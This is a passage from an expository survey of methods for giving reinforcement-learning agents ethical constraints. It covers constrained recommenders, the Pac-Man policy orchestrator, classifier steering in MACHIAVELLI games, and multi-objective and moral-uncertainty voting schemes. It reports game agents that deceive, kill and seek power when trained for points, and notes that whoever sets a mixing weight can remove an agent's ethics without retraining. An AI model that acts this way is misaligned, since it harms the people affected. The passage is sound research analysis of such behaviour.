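and plays the arm with the highest total. The designer sets σ between 0, where the agent ignores the ratings, and 1, where it ignores what the teacher taught it. To balance trying new arms against repeating what works, the agent uses a method called Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each prediction, draws a value from it at random and acts as if that value were correct. An arm the agent knows little about occasionally draws a high value, so the agent tries it.

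For the main test, Balakrishnan and colleagues took 100 users and 1,000 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and estimated the missing ratings. The collection contained no constraints, so they wrote their own table of which genres are unsuitable for which age groups. They also assigned the users' ages at random, in line with the US census. The agent never saw the table and learned only from examples based on it. These are the results over 50,000 recommendations, after 100,000 examples in which the agent had proposed actions at random:

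| Agent | Average regret | Constraints violated |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints exactly | 0.229 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

Regret is the reward the agent missed by not making the best possible recommendation. The agent with σ = 0.25 obeyed the constraints perfectly and had slightly lower regret than the agent given the constraints. The difference in regret is probably noise. The agent given the constraints needed no examples, so its regret should not depend on how many there were, yet it varied between 0.207 and 0.229 across the experiments.

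In the last two rows, lowering σ from 1 to 0.75 removed more than nine tenths of the violations and barely increased regret. Most of the violations had therefore gained the agent very little, and it had committed them only because it had no incentive to avoid them.

The sharp rise after σ = 0.5 follows from the formula. Suppose the predictions are accurate, acceptability is either 0 or 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A forbidden action then beats an allowed one only if its reward is higher by more than (1 − σ)/σ. The difference would have to exceed 3 at σ = 0.25 and 1 at σ = 0.5, both of which are impossible, but at σ = 0.75 it only has to exceed one third. Up to σ = 0.5, violations come only from mistaken predictions and random draws. At higher values, the agent also breaks constraints it has learned correctly when the extra reward is large enough.

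The experiment made obeying the constraints easier than it would be for a real recommender. The film was the context and the users were the arms, so at each step the agent received a film and chose a user to recommend it to. If it received a horror film, it could choose an adult. A real recommender is usually given the user and has to choose the film, so for a child it must find a suitable one, which the child may like less.

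Balakrishnan and colleagues were surprised to find that, in the teaching phase, an agent that proposed actions at random learned the constraints much better than one that used Thompson sampling. After 100,000 examples with σ = 0, the random agent made no errors and the Thompson sampling agent made 489. This is probably because Thompson sampling rarely proposes anything else once it has found actions the teacher approves of, so it learns little about what the teacher would forbid. An agent has to propose actions that may be unacceptable to learn where the limits are, which is harmless as long as the teacher reviews the proposals before the agent acts on them.

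The other test used real patient records for warfarin, a common anticoagulant whose dose is hard to get right. The researchers gave patients two invented features at random and ruled that anyone with both should receive no warfarin. The agent was rewarded for choosing the correct dose, so obeying this rule always meant losing reward. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.25, it made about 1,500 mistakes in 20,000 trials, with regret similar to that of an agent that knew the rule. An error rate of 7.5% might be tolerable for films, but it is hard to accept for a drug. A programmer could write this rule in one line and have no errors, so learning constraints from examples makes sense only where nobody can state them.

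Balakrishnan and colleagues also proved upper bounds on regret. The bound relative to the policy that earns the most reward includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds unless σ is 1, so the agent may keep losing reward indefinitely by obeying the constraints. Regret relative to the best policy for the weighted combination grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. This guarantee applies to teaching by Thompson sampling, which did worse in practice.

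### Two policies and an orchestrator

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to decisions that affect later ones. The delivery robot's turn at a junction determines what it can do afterwards, whereas a recommendation does not change which film comes next. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) is a shorter version with the same method and numbers.

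They build the agent in four steps:

1. Use IRL to infer a reward function from demonstrations of acceptable behavior.
2. Train a constraint policy, π_C, on the inferred reward.
3. Train a separate policy, π_R, on the task reward alone.
4. Train an orchestrator to choose, at every step, which of the two policies acts.

The IRL method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of ghosts Pac-Man eats. It counts how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations, discounting later occurrences, and looks for weights under which an optimal agent would produce similar counts. It returns several candidate sets of weights. The designer picks one by looking at how agents trained on each set behave, so the method still relies on a person to recognize acceptable behavior.

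The orchestrator is a contextual bandit whose arms are the two policies. It observes some features of the current state, picks a policy by Thompson sampling and carries out whatever action that policy recommends. It then receives this training reward:

r = λ · ( r_C + γV_C(s′) ) + (1 − λ) · ( r_R + γV_R(s′) )

Here r_C is the immediate reward under the inferred reward function, r_R is the immediate task reward, and s′ is the next state. V_C is the value of that state if the constraint policy acts from then on, and V_R is its value if the reward-seeking policy does. The designer chooses λ. When λ = 0 the orchestrator always plays π_R, and when λ = 1 it always plays π_C.

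The next-state values are included because an ordinary bandit ignores how a choice affects later rewards. At the junction, the delivery robot loses 1 whether it turns onto the short route or the safe one, and nobody is harmed there, so immediate rewards alone would give no basis for choosing between the two policies. Adding the next-state values makes each bracket a one-step estimate of a Q-value, which reflects what lies further along each route.

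The two values rest on incompatible assumptions. V_R is calculated on the assumption that the reward-seeking policy will stay in control, and V_C on the assumption that the constraint policy will. If the agent switches back and forth, neither value describes its future. For example, when Pac-Man is next to an edible ghost, his position looks promising according to V_R, because π_R would eat the ghost, and almost harmless according to V_C, because π_C would walk away.

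Noothigattu and colleagues give two reasons for not using the constraint policy all the time. People who are good at demonstrating what to avoid may be poor at the task, and there may be no demonstrations in places that are too dangerous or too dull. They also hope that an agent with both policies will find combinations that no demonstrator thought of.

### Learning not to eat ghosts

In this version of Pac-Man, the agent earns 10 points for each of 97 dots, 500 for clearing the board and 200 for eating a ghost. It loses 500 if a ghost catches it and 1 for every step. Ghosts are edible, or "scared," for a short time after Pac-Man swallows one of two capsules. Pac-Man can eat each of the two ghosts twice, so with at least 100 steps, the score cannot exceed 970 + 500 + 800 − 100 = 2,170.

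The researchers declared that eating ghosts was wrong and taught the agent this only by example. Avoiding eating ghosts lowers the highest possible score to 1,370. To produce the examples, they trained a third policy on the ordinary score minus 1,000 for each ghost eaten, and had it play 100 games. They replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error.

| | Weight in the game's reward | Weight inferred from the demonstrations, rescaled |
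|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −225 |

IRL recovered the prohibition on eating ghosts. The constraint policy trained on the weights IRL learned averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1,268.52 points per game. The reward-seeking policy averaged 1,675.86 points and scored 2,144 in its best game.

This is a good result for IRL, but the conditions were favorable. The designers had listed four features, including the number of ghosts eaten, so the agent only had to learn that feature's weight and did not have to discover that ghosts mattered. If the delivery robot's features included distance and time but not harm to people, no weights could express why a careful driver takes the safe route.

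The errors were also easier to handle than human errors would be, because a random move is as likely to lead away from a ghost as toward one, so most of the errors cancel out over 100 games. Human errors are often systematic, like those of the speeding drivers whose records would mislead ethics shaping. A demonstrator who ate a ghost whenever one was very close would teach the agent that this was acceptable.

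The orchestrator's context consisted of a constant and the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest scared ghost. With moderate values of λ above the threshold discussed below, it learned to use π_R when no ghost was scared and π_C when at least one was, so Pac-Man played for points until it swallowed a capsule, then followed the constraint policy until the ghosts recovered. Noothigattu and colleagues call this very intuitive, and it is, since Pac-Man can't break the rule when there is no edible ghost. They say they chose such a small context to demonstrate this behavior. The orchestrator had nothing else to observe, so it could hardly have based its switching on anything other than scared ghosts.

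### Why the behavior flips near λ = 0.22

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each of many values of λ. The agent ate a lot of ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22.

A rough calculation shows why there is a flip at all. They had rescaled the inferred weights so that the absolute values added up to about the same total as the weights in the game's reward. The original weights add up to 1,210 and the inferred ones to 1.263, of which the ghost accounts for 0.971. Rescaling therefore turns the penalty for a ghost into about 930. Leaving out the next-state values, the orchestrator receives

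−930λ + 200(1 − λ)

for eating a ghost, which is zero when λ = 200/1,130, or about 0.18.

| λ | Immediate reward for eating a ghost | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Always played π_R |
| 0.1 | 87 | Ate many ghosts |
| 0.18 | about 0 | Ate many ghosts |
| 0.215 | −43 | Ate many ghosts |
| 0.22 | −49 | Near the tipping point |
| 0.4 | −252 | Ate almost none |
| 1 | −930 | Always played π_C |

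The observed threshold is a little higher than 0.18. Between 0.18 and 0.215, the agent kept eating ghosts although each one reduced its immediate reward. A ghost would have to be worth about 260 to the reward-seeking side, instead of 200, to produce the observed threshold. The next-state values could account for the difference, because moving toward a scared ghost raises V_R and hardly affects V_C. Neither version of the paper explains the threshold's exact location.

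The calculation also explains why Pac-Man abruptly stops eating ghosts as λ rises. Every ghost is worth the same 200 points and carries the same penalty, so they all stop being worth eating at about the same value of λ. A designer therefore could not make Pac-Man eat ghosts only in emergencies by adjusting λ. In the film recommender, the rewards for forbidden recommendations vary, so they stop being worthwhile at different values of σ, and the number of violations changes more gradually.

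The threshold of 0.22 depends on how the researchers rescaled the inferred reward, so it does not necessarily mean that the agent needs to give ethics only a fifth of the weight. IRL cannot determine the overall size of a reward, since multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. The researchers matched the totals, which is reasonable but arbitrary. Matching the value of a dot would be just as reasonable, and would make the penalty for eating a ghost about 3,400 and move the point where the immediate rewards cancel to 0.06. Matching the value of a win would make the penalty about 8,800 and move that point to 0.02. The demonstrations and the demonstrator's disapproval of eating ghosts would be the same in each case.

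Even the relative sizes of the weights are uncertain. As a check, Noothigattu and colleagues ran IRL on games played by π_R, whose true reward they knew. The inferred weights led to nearly the same best policy, as they had hoped, but made a ghost worth about 116 dots instead of the true 20. This error does not matter to an agent that uses only the inferred reward. But an orchestrator adds that reward to another one, so its size determines which reward prevails. The designer therefore has to find λ by trying several values and counting the ghosts eaten.

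### Whether switching beats a single policy

The case for an orchestrator would be strongest if the mixed agent ate as few ghosts as the constraint policy and scored more points. Both versions of the paper plot the average score against λ, where λ = 1 is the constraint policy alone. Their text describes when the agent switches, but does not give any mixed agent's score or how much the agent gains by switching.

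The orchestrator could add at most about 100 points, or 8%, to the constraint policy's score of 1,268.52, because no agent that leaves the ghosts alone can score more than 1,370. The constraint policy already played well because it learned from a trained Pac-Man player that avoided ghosts. One of the main arguments for an orchestrator was that human demonstrators may be bad at the task, which the experiment did not test because that would have required clumsy demonstrators.

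Switching can also waste effort. Suppose the delivery robot's reward-seeking policy drives 3 steps down the short route before the orchestrator detects a person ahead and switches to the constraint policy. The robot drives 3 steps back and then takes the safe route, for a total of 14 steps and a return of 20 − 14 = 6. Its return would have been 12 if it had used the constraint policy from the start. The Pac-Man agent could lose points in a similar way. The reward-seeking policy may make a detour to a capsule so that Pac-Man can eat ghosts, but once he has swallowed the capsule, the orchestrator switches to a policy that avoids eating them.

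An agent with a single merged reward would not have this problem, and the 2018 preprint describes two ways to build one. The designer could add the inferred reward to the task reward and train one policy on the sum. Or the designer could let π_R play many games, mix these with the original demonstrations, and run IRL on the whole collection. The second option looks less promising, because half the examples would show Pac-Man hunting ghosts and the other half would show it avoiding them. Noothigattu and colleagues report no test of either option and say they combined policies instead for interpretability.

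In principle, the merged reward has the advantage. If the two rewards are weighted λ and 1 − λ, the best policy for their weighted sum scores at least as high on that sum as any way of switching between π_R and π_C, because every way of switching is itself a policy that the single agent could have adopted. An orchestrator can do better only if the merged policy is harder to learn. The policy that produced the demonstrations was close to a merged agent, since it had been trained on the game's score with a penalty for ghosts. The researchers write that it played well while avoiding ghosts as far as possible, but they do not report its score.

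The orchestrator does make λ easier to change, because only the bandit needs retraining, which took 100 games. With a merged reward, each new weight requires training a new policy. This matters because the rescaling problem prevents designers from knowing the right λ in advance.

### What an observer can see

Noothigattu and colleagues present interpretability as the main benefit of their design. They cite a definition of transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision-making, and argue that Wu and Lin's ethics shaping lacks transparency because it maintains only one policy. With an orchestrator, an observer can see at each step which policy is in control. In Pac-Man, the observer can usually also see why, because the choice depends on a simple function of one distance. Noothigattu and colleagues also write that ethics shaping learns from demonstrations by IRL, the method Wu and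 Lin set out to avoid.

Knowing which policy was in control would give accident investigators a starting point that a single-policy agent doesn't offer. If the delivery robot injured somebody while the reward-seeking policy was in control, an investigator would look at the orchestrator, which should have switched policies. If the constraint policy was in control, the fault probably lies in the demonstrations or in what IRL inferred from them.

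But the record shows only which policy was in control, not why the constraint policy turned left, and the researchers acknowledge that the policies themselves may not be interpretable. In their experiment, at least π_R was fairly simple, since it computed its Q-values as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest food. A neural network in its place would be much harder to inspect, and the orchestrator would not make that easier.

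The label can also mislead. The constraint policy has learned to eat dots and win as well as to avoid ghosts, so an observer who sees it in control cannot conclude that a moral consideration produced the move. Often both policies would have made the same move, so it makes no difference which was in control. During training, the orchestrator uses Thompson sampling and sometimes picks a policy because of a lucky draw. The agent is then experimenting, but an observer could easily read more into the switch.

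The experiment measured points scored and ghosts eaten. It did not test whether watching the switching helped people predict Pac-Man's next move or find faults more quickly, which one would want to know before relying on this kind of transparency. In further work, the researchers wanted to develop IRL that needs only one or two demonstrations, and to learn λ from demonstrations as well. They also expected real demonstrators to disagree about what behavior is acceptable, and suggested grouping the demonstrations by person. This could produce several constraint policies, and the orchestrator would then have to choose between people's moral views as well as between ethics and points.

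### Later systems that combine policies at run time

Djallel Bouneffouf, who worked on both the recommender and the orchestrator, later contributed to similar work on language models. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) start with several dialogue agents, each trained separately to follow one moral value. The system extracts features from a user's message and uses them to combine the responses that suit it best. These features serve the same role as the distance to a scared ghost in Pac-Man. Dognin and colleagues report better alignment with human values than the previous state of the art.

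Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, combine such agents in several layers. (This is Yuanhong Wu, not the Wu who proposed ethics shaping.) They fine-tune one model for each value, combine the models in various ways, and reduce the combinations to the original number of models. They report that this outperforms single agents, a single layer of combination and earlier ways of aggregating responses. They argue that differences between the agents help to reduce conflict and redundancy.

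Both systems are harder to follow than the Pac-Man agent. Its orchestrator let one policy act at a time, so it was always clear which one had acted. A reply that merges several models' responses may draw on all of them. But these systems can handle messages that raise more than one moral consideration at once, where picking a single policy would mean ignoring some of those considerations.

The classifier-based steering in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, by researchers at the company Kitware, stays closer to games. The agents play text-based adventures from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which labels the available choices for deception, killing, power-seeking and other attributes. In each scene, the researchers use their classifiers to produce a second set of action probabilities, with lower probabilities for objectionable actions. The agent then acts on a weighted average:

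π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_attribute(a)

They call this averaging policy shaping, after a method Griffith and colleagues devised for human feedback, but that method multiplies the two sets of probabilities. The results can differ greatly. Suppose there are two possible actions, one harmful and one harmless, and the trained agent gives the harmful one a probability of 0.9 while the classifier gives it 0.05. Multiplying and rescaling gives the harmful action a probability of 0.32. Averaging with α = 0.5 gives it 0.475, and would still give it 0.45 if the classifier's probability were zero.

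Drawing an action from such an average is the same as tossing a biased coin at every step to decide which set of probabilities to use. The method is therefore an orchestrator whose choices don't depend on the context. The table gives results over ten games. The last two columns are scaled so that a random agent scores 100.

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
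|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained for points, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Trained for points, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |

With α = 0.5, violations fell by 62 points and power-seeking by 67, but the agent lost nearly half of its game points. It kept only about a fifth of its lead over the random agent and committed as many violations. The artificial conscience is an older method that subtracts a penalty from the Q-values during training when a classifier labels an action harmful. It achieved almost the same reduction in violations and kept nearly nine tenths of the lead in points. On these figures, the main argument for steering an agent after training is that it avoids retraining.

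The averages understate what the method can do for a particular attribute, because each agent in the two middle rows was steered on only one attribute. For intended harm, the score fell from 172 to 75 with α = 0.5 and to 47 with α = 1, compared with 114 for the artificial conscience.

The coin toss probably explains much of the lost reward. In a scene where no choice is objectionable, the classifiers have little basis for preferring one to another, so half of the agent's moves are close to random. The Pac-Man orchestrator avoided this by leaving π_R in control whenever no ghost was scared. Letting α depend on the scene might save many of the points, and the classifiers already provide most of the information needed to do this. They were correct about 89% of the time on average and detected about 90% of the cases in which an attribute was present.

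The newer method is worse in one respect because it evaluates each action separately, with no equivalent of the earlier method's next-state values. It can reject a choice labeled as killing, but not an innocent-looking choice that leaves killing as the only option two scenes later.

Suppressing one kind of wrongdoing also affected others. Agents steered away from killing tended to cause less physical harm and seek less power, but killing and deception were negatively correlated. The researchers suggest that the games often offer deception as a milder alternative to violence. A single inferred reward, like the one for Pac-Man, would have to set the trade-off between killing and deception in advance. This method lets the designer change the trade-off at any time, although it gives every chosen attribute equal weight.

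The same control works in the other direction. The researchers took agents trained with an artificial conscience and steered them toward violations. For deception, killing and intended harm, the agents' scores came close to those of agents trained without one. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because somebody may need to undo training that instilled the wrong values. But anyone who can set α can also remove the ethics without retraining the agent. Anyone who can set λ to 0 can do the same to the Pac-Man agent, which will eat every ghost it can catch once the orchestrator has been retrained for 100 games.

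## Combining several moral objectives in one agent

The Pac-Man agent had one moral rule, and its designers only had to weigh that rule against points. Most agents outside games would face several moral considerations, which can conflict. The delivery robot, for example, might be carrying medicine that somebody needs by noon when it comes across a person who has fallen. It has a duty to deliver on time and a duty to help, but it cannot fulfill both, so even people who accept both duties have to decide which takes priority.

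People also disagree about what makes an action right. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, might lie to save a life, while a deontologist, who judges actions by whether they follow moral rules, might refuse. A designer who gives the agent a single ethical reward has to settle these disagreements before training starts.

### One number for each objective

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, considered the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems, all of which require an agent to take account of several factors that may conflict. Utility functions can represent these factors, but Vamplew and colleagues argued that maximizing a single expected utility supports such decisions poorly. They recommended keeping the utilities separate, in a vector, and choosing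 by a rule that need not be a weighted sum. One of their reasons, which Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) repeat in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, is that the relative scale of the rewards heavily influences what an agent learns from a weighted sum.

A vector of rewards contains one number for each objective, R(s, a) = (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ), so each policy has a vector of values (V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ). One policy may be safer and another faster, and the vectors alone do not determine which is better. The designer needs a further rule, and three are common:

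- A weighted sum multiplies each value by a fixed weight and picks the policy with the highest total, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ.
- A ranking, or lexicographic order, picks the best policy on the most important objective and uses the next objective only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word.
- A threshold rules out every policy that falls below a minimum on one objective, then picks the best remaining policy on another.

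These rules can choose different actions. Suppose the delivery robot can also take a side street, and the second objective is to avoid squeezing past pedestrians on narrow pavements. The last three columns show the task return minus a weight w for each pedestrian.

| Route | Steps | Pedestrians passed | Task return | w = 0.3 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
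| Side street | 7 | 4 | 13 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 11 |
| Safe | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The weighted sum favors the short route when w is below 0.4 and the safe route when w is above 0.4. No weight makes the side street best. But if the designer sets a threshold of at most five pedestrians per trip, the robot takes the side street. A ranking that puts pedestrians first selects the safe route.

The threshold is not obviously the better rule here, because it ignores any difference below the limit, and so the robot passes four pedestrians to save a single step. The designer must also decide whether the limit applies to every trip or to the average. A robot that tosses a coin between the short and safe routes passes five pedestrians on average, and its average return is 14, higher than the side street's 13. If the limit applies to the average, the robot would toss the coin and never use the side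 street.

Vamplew and Foale (2021) extend the argument for vector rewards from ethics to intelligence in general, in reply to the hypothesis that maximizing a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence. Ghasemi and Crowley recommend giving each virtue its own component of the reward, so that designers can see the trade-offs and select policies that meet a minimum on each virtue. They present this as a way to avoid collapsing virtues into one number, but the method they describe includes a function that does so, and the benefit is mainly that designers can examine the trade-off before choosing it.

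### When moral theories share no scale

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied the vector idea to disagreement between moral theories. Each theory i has a choice-worthiness function, Wᵢ(s, a, s′), which serves as an ethical reward, and a credence, Cᵢ, which is the probability that the agent or its designer assigns to the theory. The credences add up to 1. The designer could set them from their own beliefs or from a survey.

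The obvious approach is to maximize expected choice-worthiness, using the reward

R(s, a, s′) = Σ Cᵢ · Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

Armstrong's agent weighted its candidate utilities in much the same way. In Cake or Death, the weighting made sense only because both views of ethics used the same unit, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology have one in common.

They illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for X people and the agent can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will hit one person. Utilitarianism counts the people harmed, so it gives switching −1 and doing nothing −X. Deontology, as they model it, counts only harm the agent causes, so it gives switching −1 and doing nothing 0. Multiplying deontology's numbers by 10 would express the same preferences, but it can change what the agent does. With five people on the track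 and equal credence in the two theories, switching gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 on the utilitarian side and loses 0.5 on the deontological side, so the agent switches. After the multiplication, the loss is 5, so the agent does nothing.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for a procedure in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units. This requirement, which they call the principle of proportional say, leads them to voting. They first use the formula above to merge theories that share a scale into one, then apply voting to the theories that remain.

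Arrow's theorem shows a limit of voting by considering two properties that a voting system ought to have. Pareto efficiency means that the agent never chooses an action if every theory prefers the same alternative to it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding an option the agent does not choose never changes its choice among the others. With three or more options, the only deterministic system with both properties is one in which a single theory always decides.

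An agent that tried to avoid the theorem by picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, could take drastic action on the recommendation of a very unlikely theory. Suppose an anti-technology theory with a credence of 0.1% recommends shutting down the internet forever. If the agent drew a theory at every step, it would have a 63% chance of shutting it down within 1,000 steps.

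### Nash voting and variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman propose two systems. In the first, Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and has a budget of votes for the whole episode. At each step, the agent votes for or against every action, and the size of its votes is deducted from its budget. The program multiplies each agent's votes by the credence in its theory and carries out the action with the highest total. Each agent learns to use its budget to best serve its theory. The system is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy.

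When each vote costs the square of its size, it matters that the credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets. Suppose deontology has a credence of 40% and utilitarianism 60%. If these were the budgets, deontology could cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and utilitarianism √0.6 ≈ 0.77. But if the designer split deontology into two versions with a credence of 20% each, then even if the two agreed about everything, they could cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes between them and would win.

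Variance voting removes the strategy. The program computes each theory's votes directly from its Q-values and chooses the action with the highest

Σ Cᵢ · ( Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s) ) / σᵢ

μᵢ(s) is the average of the theory's Q-values over the actions available in s. To find σᵢ, the program computes the variance of those Q-values in each state, averages it over the states the agent meets, and takes the square root. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying a theory's Q-values by 10 also multiplies σᵢ by 10, so the change cancels out.

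The Q-values have to reflect the policy that the theories jointly produce. Ordinary Q-learning would update each theory's Q-values as if the agent's next action will be the best one according to that theory. Ecoffet and Lehman instead use the action the agent actually takes next, as SARSA does.

### Four trolley problems

They tested both systems in small grids. They varied the number of people on the main track from 1 to 10 and recorded the agent's choice for 300 values of X and 300 divisions of credence.

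| Gridworld | What it adds to the trolley problem | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Nothing | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | Switches more readily as X rises |
| Double | The agent can push a large man onto the track; the switch diverts the trolley toward two people | Pushes or does nothing, never switches | Switches if credences are similar |
| Guard | The agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man | Almost never lies without pushing | Almost never lies without pushing |
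| Doomsday | The agent can harm a very large number of people | Unaffected by the extra option | Does nothing in many cases where it used to switch |

In the classic trolley problem, each Nash agent uses its entire voting budget on the only decision it will face. A theory with 51% credence therefore outvotes one with 49%, even with ten people on the track. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in one episode, with a single budget and an unknown number of people in the second, the agents saved votes if little was at stake in the first, so the result depended somewhat on the number of people.

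In the double trolley problem, switching is a compromise between pushing and doing nothing. Utilitarianism assigns −1 to pushing, −2 to switching and −X to doing nothing, where X is the number of people on the track. Deontology assigns −4, −1 and 0. When X is large enough, switching is close to the best option under both theories, but under Nash voting, one theory's best option can win if that theory has slightly more credence. Under variance voting, an agent with equal credence in both theories switches if more than about three people are on the track, according to a simplified calculation that treats the problem as a single choice among the three outcomes.

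The guard problem tests the Q-values. Lying without pushing is pointless, since the lie is wrong under deontology and achieves nothing under utilitarianism. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent often did this anyway. The utilitarian votes, which were based on the assumption that a push would follow, led the agent to lie, and the deontological votes then prevented the push. Updating the Q-values with the agent's actual next action fixed the problem, apart from rare errors in training.

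Variance voting did worst in the doomsday problem. Doomsday is bad under both theories, but its value is −300 under utilitarianism and only −10 under deontology. Adding the option therefore raises σ much more for utilitarianism and weakens its votes on the other options. Suppose the agent faces a single choice among the listed outcomes, with ten people on the track. Without the doomsday option, it switches when the credence in utilitarianism is above about 37%. With the option, that threshold rises to about 78%. The designer could delete any option that is bad under every theory, but this rule would not remove doomsday if a third theory with a tiny credence favored it.

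In the classic problem, variance voting responds to the number of people on the track only because σ is an average over episodes with different numbers. If every training episode had five people on the track, dividing by σ would cancel the factor of five, and the theory with more credence would always win. This is a weakness of the method, because what counts as high stakes depends on which other situations the designer included in training.

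Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting is Pareto efficient, so by Arrow's theorem it must sometimes respond to irrelevant alternatives. They suspect, without proof, that Nash voting ignores irrelevant alternatives but is not Pareto efficient. They do not recommend one system over the other. Nash voting was often unstable in training, and variance voting can be too. They construct a small MDP in which choosing either action changes the variances enough to favor the other, so the algorithm alternates forever. Each result comes from a single training run, and where training was unstable, they showed the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium.

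Once the variances settle, variance voting is equivalent to training on one reward in which theory i has the weight Cᵢ/σᵢ. This gives the designer a principled way to set the weights, but the method still uses a weighted sum, so it would never send the delivery robot down the side street. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents under many divisions of credence, so a designer can change the credences without retraining.

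### A weight large enough to guarantee ethical behavior

A weighted sum is less of a problem if the designer always wants ethics to take priority over the task. In the example with three routes, every weight above 0.4 selects the safe route, just as a ranking would. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues showed in 2021 how to calculate such a weight. The earlier work on Pac-Man had relied on trying different values of λ and counting the ghosts eaten.

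They give the agent three rewards. R₀ is the task reward, R_N penalizes breaking norms, and R_E rewards praiseworthy actions. They keep the last two apart so that an agent cannot make up for broken norms by accumulating good deeds. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible value on both R_N and R_E, and ethical-optimal if it also earns the most task reward of any ethical policy. The agent trains on

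R₀ + w · (R_N + R_E)

They prove that some weight w makes every optimal policy for this sum ethical-optimal. Every unethical policy earns less combined ethical reward than an ethical one, so a large enough w outweighs any advantage the unethical policy has on the task. The proof only has to rule out finitely many deterministic policies, and the one that needs the largest weight determines w.

Their example is the public civility game, the one about rubbish that recurs in this team's papers. Rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent earns 20 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, loses 10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and gains 10 for pushing it into a bin. The algorithm finds three policies that are best for some weight:

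| Policy | Task value | Value for norms | Value for praiseworthy acts | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At w = 0.7, the second and third policies are both worth 2.27. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest w = 0.71, and an agent trained by Q-learning in the resulting environment learned to use the bin. But at that weight the third policy is worth only 0.02 more than the second, so a small error in the learned values could reverse the choice. A larger weight would be safer, and the proof covers it too.

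The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The MDP is finite, and the agent's policy does not change over time.
- At least one policy achieves the highest possible value on norms and on praiseworthy acts at once.
- The designer has already specified the ethical rewards, and they are correct.

The proof also concerns optimal policies, so it does not cover an agent that is still learning or that stops at a slightly worse policy. The algorithm has to compare policies in advance to calculate the weight, and this is more demanding than training one agent.

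Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify the second condition by the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it excludes many of the cases that motivated using several objectives. If delivering the medicine late breaks a norm and helping the fallen person is praiseworthy, one policy is best on norms and another is best on praiseworthy acts. No policy then counts as ethical, and the theorem does not apply.

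The weight must also work from every state the agent could be in. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calculated it for a simulation in which an agent can rescue drowning people on the way to its goal. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the initial state, but it had to be 3.56 to work from all states, because the agent might be about to reach its goal when it has to turn back. The paper compares the resulting agent with one that strictly prioritizes one duty over another. The agent with the weighted reward learned that it could sometimes do something else before a rescue and still arrive in time.

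Later work extended the guarantee. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez designed environments in which several agents learn together and all put a shared ethical objective ahead of their own. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues turned to ranked values. When duties conflict, the ranking determines which takes priority. Their agent learned to act on safety, achievement (its own task) and comfort, and it behaved differently when the order changed. Treating the task as one of the values lets a designer rank it above comfort but below safety, which seems closer to how people think than putting every moral value ahead of every task. The researchers also measured how the computation needed for the guarantee changes with the number of values.

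### Ethics as a limit on policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, leave the task reward alone. They object that small changes to a reward can produce large and unpredictable changes in behavior, and that a single reward forces designers to convert ethics and task performance into the same units. Instead, they define a moral principle, ρ, which classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The system then solves

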